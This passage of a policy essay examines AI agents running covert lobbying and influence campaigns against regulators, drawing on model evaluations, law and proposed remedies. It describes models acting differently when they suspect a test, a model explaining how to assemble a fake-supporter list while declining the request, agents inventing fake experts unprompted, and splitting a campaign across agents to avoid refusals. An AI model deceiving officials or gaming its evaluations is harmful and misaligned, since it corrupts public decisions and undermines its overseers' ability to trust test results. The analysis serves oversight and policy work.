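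In the first of two scenarios, the model runs an astroturfing campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and tries to inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture. Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the choice of platforms and the length of the campaign. The model attempts each level eight times, for a total of 48 runs. Anthropic scores the runs out of 32 and reports the median score at the hardest level.

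Developers run the test on a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse harmful requests. This shows them what the model could do if it didn't refuse, which matters if someone bypasses its refusals or steals it.

Anthropic rebuilt the test for the release of Claude Opus 5. Creating an account became harder, the model could now read replies to its posts, and an operator could change the campaign's objective partway through. Anthropic also rewrote the scoring rules and raised the number of attempts from three to eight. It then tested several existing models under the new rules:

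| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Domestic polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

An older version of the test, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, had the same two scenarios. It also included moderation and users who pushed back, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method. But its difficulty levels differed in the strength of the platforms' defences rather than the size of the campaign, and it was scored differently, so its results don't belong in the table.

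Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need "substantial human direction" for many steps of a real campaign and was well below the level needed to run one autonomously. Mythos 5.1 scored 6 points higher on voter suppression and 2.5 points higher on polarisation, which put it in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) ranks that model's helpful-only version above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

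Moving from "well below" the Tier 2 range to within it is a large change in rating for a difference of 2.5 points on one of the two scenarios. In its account of the test, Anthropic doesn't state the score at which the range begins. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests, asking what results would have changed the company's mind. Without a published cut-off, readers can't easily tell whether the next model has reached it or Anthropic has changed it.

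### Why the result was inconclusive

Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 as "inconclusive" for Tier 2 for two reasons. The first is that the test appears to be saturated, meaning that the model scores too close to the maximum for the test to separate models near the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points below the maximum on voter suppression and 3.5 below on polarisation. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's general index of ability as showing that Claude Mythos 5.2 is nearly twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. The influence test has little room to register a gain of that size.

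The second reason is that Claude models, not people, played the social media users, so the test measured how well the campaign was run but not whether it would work on a real audience. Tier 2 depends partly on whether people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs stay changed. Models from the same family may be unusually easy for a model to persuade, since they may judge arguments by similar standards. Simulated users could also be harder to persuade than people if they read every post carefully.

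This second reason would apply even to a perfect score. A test with simulated targets can give evidence that a model is below Tier 2, as it did for Opus 5, but it can't establish that a model has reached that tier. By the time Mythos 5.1 arrived, the test could no longer give evidence that a model was below Tier 2.

What a developer should do in that position depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. A securities filing quoted by Mowshowitz shows that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold because it expected the acceleration. For manipulation, Anthropic asked whether Mythos 5.1 had "conclusively" passed the threshold, a much harder standard to meet, but it said it was strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test.

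Treating an inconclusive result as a pass would be a mistake, although waiting for proof is easier to defend here than for a biological weapon, because most influence campaigns fail and their effects are often reversible. The evidence on execution became stronger with Mythos 5.1, while the evidence on persuasion changed little.

Even the evidence on execution has gaps. With eight runs, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth best scores, so the three worst runs could have gone disastrously wrong without changing it. That may not matter to a developer comparing models, but the manufacturer gets only one attempt to influence its rule, so it needs to know how often runs fail. If all eight runs had gone well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

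The results also don't include a score for human operators. If an experienced team using ordinary software would score 30, a model that scores 29.5 would save on wages but add little new capability, whereas it could add a lot if the team would score 15. A few runs by professionals in the same simulation would help settle this.

### Elections are not rulemakings

Voter suppression and polarisation are sensible choices for a company worried about democracy, but they are quite unlike the manufacturer's problem.

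An election campaign can lose most of the people it contacts and still succeed, but a rule may depend on a dozen officials. If an agent annoys one of them, it has few others to try. In the simulation, the model can also see how its posts perform and adjust, whereas in a rulemaking it might hear nothing during eleven months of staff analysis.

In the polarisation scenario, the model must also write emotional messages, but factual arguments matter more in a rulemaking. A model that does badly at inflaming demographic groups could still find the weakest assumption in a cost estimate.

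The length of a test also matters. In a made-up example, a model completes 95% of simulated four-week campaigns. If its risk of failure stayed constant, it would complete an 18-month campaign, which is about 19.5 times as long, 37% of the time (0.95^19.5). But a test of several weeks can't show whether the risk would stay constant over 18 months.

The instruction that changes the objective partway through is closer to real political work, but in the test the operator tells the model about the change. If the agency switched to permit trading in month 7, the manufacturer's agents would have to notice the switch themselves.

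In other ways the simulation is harder than a rulemaking. Much of its difficulty comes from platforms that ban accounts, and an agency's inbox has no comparable defences. Three false experts who email officials might never meet a moderation system. The software around a model can also make a large difference. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that better software of this kind gives other models abilities similar to those of Anthropic's best. Schneier was writing about models' skill at hacking rules, but the point applies here, because a determined operator might get more out of a model than Anthropic's standard set-up does.

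So a high score is evidence that a model can manage accounts, keep to a plan and recover from setbacks. It is only weak evidence that the model knows which official to approach or when to keep quiet. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for those skills, which they call "political strategy".

### Models that suspect a test

Models can also behave differently when they suspect a situation isn't real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

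A model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested may matter more than suspicion it states. In a separate audit of its models' behaviour, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

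In tests of influence campaigns, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could skew the results in either direction. A helpful-only model that thinks its targets are simulated might take risks that would get a real campaign caught, or it might waste effort looking for traps, as Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine. A fully trained model might be more likely to refuse a harmful request if it suspects that someone is grading the answer. Developers could check for these effects by running the same campaign twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once with realistic names, delays and clutter, and comparing the results.

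### What refusals protect against

The ordinary versions of these models, with their safety training intact, refused both campaign scenarios. This is reassuring about people who openly ask Claude to suppress votes, but the manufacturer's executives would have little reason to state their aims so openly.

In Anthropic's tests of election-related requests, Mythos 5.1 did less well in longer conversations than on single messages. It responded safely to 299 of 300 harmful single-message requests and refused none of 300 harmless ones. In longer conversations, where a simulated user pushed a little further with each message, it responded appropriately 90% of the time, with a margin of error of five percentage points.

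In one of the longer conversations, a user asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with made-up identities and kept rephrasing the request after the model declined. The model never produced the list, but while declining, it described how somebody could put one together. Anthropic acknowledged that this description could make the task easier.

A 10% failure rate matters more when a user can try again. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, ten conversations would have a 65% chance of producing at least one bad response. Repeated attempts are also easier for the company to notice, and many of the failures may be minor. Still, the manufacturer needs the model's help hundreds of times, so a safeguard that usually works in one conversation isn't enough.

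Refusals do not improve steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when acting as an agent that worked with code or operated a computer. These tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. However, the stricter safeguards that distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2 concern cybersecurity and biology, and a covert lobbying campaign would rarely involve either.

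Legitimate-looking work is a bigger gap. Consider some of what the manufacturer would ask for over 18 months:

- a summary of the agency's cost model and its weakest assumptions
- a list of the officials working on the rule, with their published views
- a technical comment arguing for a five-year deadline
- a shorter version of the same argument, in the voice of a retired engineer
- a polite reply to an official who has asked the engineer a question

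A lobbyist who disclosed her client could make the first three requests, and a real retired engineer could make the last two. The deception is that the engineer doesn't exist, a fact that appears in none of the requests. A model that refused all of them would be useless to honest lobbyists, citizens' groups and people who need help writing to their government.

Models can sometimes spot a suspicious request that could be one piece of a larger campaign. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 declined to write tweets from several fictional personas reacting to a debate, because the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing. The request was suspicious because it asked for several voices at once. Someone who asked for one voice in each conversation would give the model much less evidence of a campaign, and a novelist might reasonably want all the voices together.

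An agent's memory could make refusals more likely. An agent that runs the whole campaign has to keep notes on which personas are invented, so the model reads evidence of the deception every time it starts work. An operator could hide this by splitting the campaign among agents that each see only part of it, but then no agent could check the engineer's answers against one another. The operator would have to do that checking, which brings back the human labour that the agents were supposed to replace. Refusals may not stop a covert campaign, but they could make it clumsier and more expensive.

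No published score measures this trade-off, although a developer could test it fairly easily. It could build several versions of a simulated rulemaking with 40 tasks and give them to an ordinary, fully trained model. In the first version, the company discloses its role throughout. In the second, the notes show from the start that the experts are invented, and in the third, the notes show this only at task 20. The fourth divides the work among agents that each see only part of the plan. A good model would complete the first version and stop in the others once it had enough evidence of the deception. Former officials could play the agency's staff, so that the test wouldn't depend on Claude persuading another copy of Claude.

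### Models that anyone can download

Refusals and account monitoring work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computers. They can then retrain it to stop refusing, and no company sees what they ask it to do. Most of the operators behind the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns did this. For such operators, a score from a helpful-only model is a better guide to the risk than any refusal rate.

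Schneier thinks people should assume that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the Berkman Klein Center. This is a working assumption from June 2026 and was not measured. If it holds for influence campaigns, an open model would match Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's test before the end of September 2027. The gap could be larger for influence campaigns than for programming, because open developers may put less effort into models that stay on task for weeks. It could also be smaller, because a campaign requires competent execution more than brilliance.

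The delay still gives agencies time to change how they check comments, and developers time to find out what their best models can do before similar models are widely available. But the gap is less than a year, which is short compared with a rulemaking. If the manufacturer started an 18-month campaign today with an open model and upgraded whenever a better one appeared, by month 12 it would be using a model as capable as today's best closed models. It would have that model for the last six months, when officials make the final decision.

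## How governments, experts and the law treat the risk

AI developers used to decide for themselves whether to test for manipulation. The European Union's AI Act now limits that choice by requiring providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers one way to comply. The code applies only to companies that supply models, so the manufacturer has no duties under it.

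### The EU code

Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It singles out exchanges of several messages and influence that people can't reasonably detect. An AI agent that posed as an engineer and corresponded with agency staff for months would fit this description well.

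The definition therefore covers officials as well as the public. But the code's glossary doesn't define "high-stakes decision-makers". A commissioner who votes on a national rule presumably counts, while a staff engineer who recommends an installation deadline might not. Signatories also have to read the list in light of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant effect on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale. One weakened emissions limit probably wouldn't meet that definition, but a model that could help hundreds of companies weaken rules might.

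Some critics wanted the code to be more specific, but they focused mainly on elections rather than regulation. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) asked for a list of concrete threats to democratic processes, "particularly elections", such as voter suppression and fabricated election stories.

For each of the four risks, a signatory has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It compares the results with tiers it defined in advance, which must include at least one the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or hold back the model. Independent evaluators generally have to test the model too, and testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as a realistic misuser.

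The company reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. Anthropic's published results for simulated influence campaigns had no such comparison, so the AI Office may learn more than the public.

The code also requires signatories to add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests, so an inconclusive result, like Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1, is a reason for more caution.

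Incident reporting is a weaker part of the code. Providers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The listed harms include deaths, cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to the environment, but not the corruption of a public decision. A provider that discovered the manufacturer's personas would have to report them only if the personas had led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

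Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta has not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the developers that received them.

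### California's narrower law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it covers only "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two conditions. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

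- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A covert lobbying campaign meets neither condition, even if people die as a result. If AI agents had secretly defeated Southern California's rules on gas appliances, the estimated 2,500 premature deaths would have been 50 times the law's threshold, but they would have come from years of pollution, and deceiving a regulator is not on the law's list of acts.

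SB 53 treats deception as a reportable incident only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The law seems to omit influence campaigns because of its purpose. Goodwin, a law firm, notes in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) that the law focuses on catastrophes and leaves aside more immediate problems such as misinformation. This focus won't necessarily widen with time. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers covered, but its review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

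### How experts rank the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews published evidence and doesn't rank risks or estimate their probability. In a table on cyber threats, it describes malign influence activity as at a sustained high level and treats the use of AI in real operations as confirmed. It discusses influence and manipulation under one heading, with no separate heading for influence on regulators.

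The best source for a ranking is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

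The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

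Covert influence on regulators was not one of the 24 risks. Parts of it appear in several:

| Risk in the study | Connection to a covert campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Includes persuasion, deception and political strategy, but also weapons development and hacking | 21.5% chance of catastrophe, or about 12% with precautions |
| Power centralisation | A possible result of many successful campaigns | 18% chance of catastrophe, or about 11% with precautions |
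| Disinformation and influence | Covers fake accounts and propaganda | 22.1% of experts put it among their top three concerns |

The 21.5% figure can't serve as an estimate for political strategy, because an expert thinking only about biological weapons could have given the same answer. The 22.1% figure for disinformation and influence is more informative. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the experts picked this one nearly twice as often as they would have by chance. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) worried more of them.

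The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. The survey had no question about a few false experts writing to an agency, so neither the ranking nor the percentages show whether the panel would worry about that.

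### Laws that bind the sponsor

Older laws on lobbying and fraud pose a greater risk to the manufacturer, although their drafters mostly assumed that a person would make the contacts.

| Law | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbyists' contacts with senior officials | Written public comments, most career staff and, probably, contacts made by software |
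| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People in the United States who try to influence policy for a foreign government, company or person | Campaigns for a purely American company |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying of the main EU institutions, including organised grassroots campaigns | National regulators, and personas that never ask for a meeting |
| EU AI Act's transparency rules | Chatbots that don't identify themselves, and unlabelled AI text published on matters of public interest | Who paid for the message |
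| California's 2018 bot law | Bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election | Rulemaking |
| US false-statement law | Deliberate lies to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision | Facts that nobody had a duty to disclose |
| US identity theft law | Using a real person's identity in another crime | Invented people |

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An AI agent is not an individual. An employee who supervises the agents might qualify as a lobbyist, but the one in the earlier example spent only 20 hours on reviews over 18 months. Even if all 20 hours fell in one quarter, they would be about 4% of her time. If the company is already registered because of its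 human lobbyists, it would have to include some of the cost of the agents in its reported spending, but it wouldn't have to reveal that it uses them.

Foreign agent registration would matter if the manufacturer had a foreign parent that ordered the campaign. A Washington public relations firm that ran the AI agents might then have to register, unless one of the law's commercial exemptions applied. If the parent ran the AI agents itself from abroad, it's unclear who would register, since the law is written for foreign agents who act within the United States. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, an article in The Regulatory Review, reports that prosecutors have used other laws against foreign bot networks, including money laundering statutes and a law on economic emergencies. It describes this as case-by-case enforcement that leaves most of the machinery behind such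 campaigns in place.

The EU's register defines lobbying more broadly, and would cover organising a residents' campaign that is presented as spontaneous. But its main sanction is removal from the register, which bars a company from meetings with senior officials. That would have little effect on a persona that only sends emails.

The AI Act comes closer to addressing the central deception. Since August, people must be told when they are dealing with an interactive AI system, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest must be labelled, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the manufacturer's "retired engineer" were software that answered a European official's questions, the disclosure rule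 would probably apply. However, the labelling rule doesn't cover private emails, because they aren't published, and it exempts published text that a person has reviewed and that someone takes editorial responsibility for.

California's bot law covers sales and elections, so it would not apply to a campaign to influence a rulemaking. SB 1159, a bill the state legislature passed in August, directly addresses false contacts with agencies, but a state law could do little about comments to a federal agency. State laws may also face a federal challenge. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to contest state AI laws, and bot disclosure laws are among its possible targets, according to The Regulatory Review.

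The strongest American law against a covert AI campaign to influence regulation is the ban on false statements to the federal government, which carries up to five years in prison. It applies to an executive who approves a comment from an engineer who doesn't exist, even if software wrote and sent the comment. Putting a real resident's name on the comment could add an identity theft charge.

Wire fraud law would be hard to use against a covert campaign to influence regulation, because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2020 the US Supreme Court threw out the fraud convictions of officials who had closed lanes on the George Washington Bridge for political revenge. It ruled that they had interfered with a regulatory decision but had not been trying to take property. Prosecutors would have a similar problem with a company that tricked an agency into loosening a limit, because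 the company would be keeping its own money.

Two gaps remain in the false-statement law. If the manufacturer pays a real engineer and she doesn't mention the payment in her comment, she has probably committed no crime unless some rule required her to disclose it. The second gap is specific to AI agents, and it appears if an executive tells an agent to get the limit relaxed and the agent invents the engineer on its own. The law punishes people who knowingly lie, and here no person knew about the lie. Prosecutors could try to show that the executive deliberately avoided finding out, and the agent's logs might help them. But a company that gives vague instructions and never reads the logs would be harder to convict than one that planned the deception. Lawmakers could close this second gap with a civil penalty for false statements a company's AI agents make to a regulator, regardless of what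 its executives knew.

### Severe AI risk or cheaper corruption?

Whether AI laws should cover these campaigns depends partly on how much harm they could do. In the earlier example of the manufacturer's campaign, a weaker limit cost nearby residents $300 million in total, far below the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic. If companies ran 200 such campaigns a year, and each raised the chance of a weaker rule by two percentage points, they would weaken four extra rules a year on average, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. At that rate, the harm would take more than 80 years to reach $100 billion.

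People who consider this a severe risk can point to damage that outlasts any one rule. An agency that accepts a false cost estimate may use it again in the next rule, and one fooled by invented experts may stop trusting real ones. Some agencies also guard against much bigger dangers than a factory's vapour, including pandemics, nuclear accidents and AI itself. Saeri and colleagues note that competition tempts AI developers to press governments for weaker regulation. The experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for managing AI's risks, so this pressure could weaken how both manage them.

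Another concern is that AI agents could concentrate power. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is widely shared today partly because governments and companies need other people's labour, thinking and consent. With agents, fewer people have to agree to a secret campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the related possibility that a small group could tamper with a widely used model and gain covert influence over its behaviour, though nobody has established that this is feasible in practice.

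The opposing view is that covert campaigns run by AI agents would be ordinary corruption with cheaper labour. The broadband companies' campaign against net neutrality produced millions of fake comments without modern AI, and a company's opponents can use agents too. On this view, calling the problem an AI risk distracts from hidden funding and weak lobbying laws, which help companies whether or not they use AI.

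One reply is that cheaper labour makes more rules worth attacking. If getting a rule is worth $10 million to a company, raising the chance of getting it by two percentage points is worth $200,000. No sensible company would pay consultants $1 million for that, but it might pay $50,000 for agents. Obscure rules that nobody previously bothered to corrupt could then become targets, and they are the least likely to have organised defenders.

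Sceptics can answer that anti-corruption enforcement exists to deal with many small losses. They can add that AI companies hardly need secrecy to influence AI policy, since big technology firms already lobby heavily in the open. A hidden campaign would give these firms less additional influence than it would give a company with no lobbyists.

The sceptics seem right about an emissions limit, but their case is weaker for rules that guard against disasters. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by five percentage points, making the rule worth $50 billion. A campaign that lowered the rule's chance of adoption by two percentage points would do $1 billion in expected harm, compared with $6 million for the manufacturer's campaign, even though the agents' skill and their effect on the decision are the same. This is a reason to give the strongest protection to the few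 agencies that handle such rules and to leave most other cases to ordinary law.

### Comparing the remedies

No one has tested any of the main proposals against a covert campaign run by AI agents, so the evidence for them is indirect.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Effect on lawful advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | Weak, since many honest people use AI to write | Low | May stigmatise people who need help with writing |
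| Disclosing sponsors | Good theoretical reasons, but no direct test | Low | May deter donors to unpopular causes |
| Verifying comments | Checks have exposed real cases of mass fabrication | Low for a sample, high for everyone | Small for a sample; strict identity checks exclude some people |
| Reporting by AI providers | Providers have found real campaigns | Moderate | Could expose honest clients' plans |
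| Logging contacts with officials | Plausible but untested | Moderate | Could deter whistleblowers unless some entries stay confidential |

An agency that can ask only one question should ask who paid for a submission, because hidden payments can mislead officials even when every statement is true. The question would also help prosecutors, because a paid engineer who now says nothing about her client would have to disclose the payment or commit a crime by deliberately lying to the government. To protect small donors, the agency could ask only about payments above a few thousand dollars. American courts might still object. The Regulatory Review notes that the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech and that judges have been sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage it.

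Verifying every commenter would be expensive and would do little to stop a handful of convincing experts. An agency could instead check only the people whose evidence it plans to rely on. If 20 commenters supplied facts that might change the emissions limit, and each took two hours to check, one employee could do the work in a week.

AI providers have the best record of finding campaigns, and the EU is looking for ways to use what providers know. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about how models are used in the real world could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Adding covert influence on public decisions to the code's list of reportable incidents would be a modest next step.

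Automatic reporting would be a mistake, though. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's customers do regulatory work and ten of them run covert campaigns. A detector that flags 80% of covert campaigns and 1% of honest customers would flag eight campaigns and about 100 honest customers. The government would receive the private strategies of about 100 companies and citizens' groups that were trying to influence it. Providers should have staff investigate before they report anything, and should report the deception without handing over the client's legal arguments. Reporting also wouldn't cover campaigns that run on downloaded models.

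Contact logs can work whichever AI model a campaign uses. The White House office that reviews rules already publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders, and agencies could also log substantive emails and calls to the staff who write a rule. If 12 officials each had five such contacts a week for 18 months, and each contact took two minutes to record, the log would take about 13 hours of each official's time. Two officials could then discover that the same retired engineer had been writing to both of them. If the log were public, environmental groups could answer arguments they would otherwise never see, and a quiet campaign would lose much of its advantage.

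Logging contacts with an agency could discourage a worker from reporting a leak at the manufacturer's plant, so the agency would need to keep some names confidential while still recording each contact. A false whistleblower could abuse that exception, but the agency could reduce the danger by relying on confidential claims only after an inspector confirms them.
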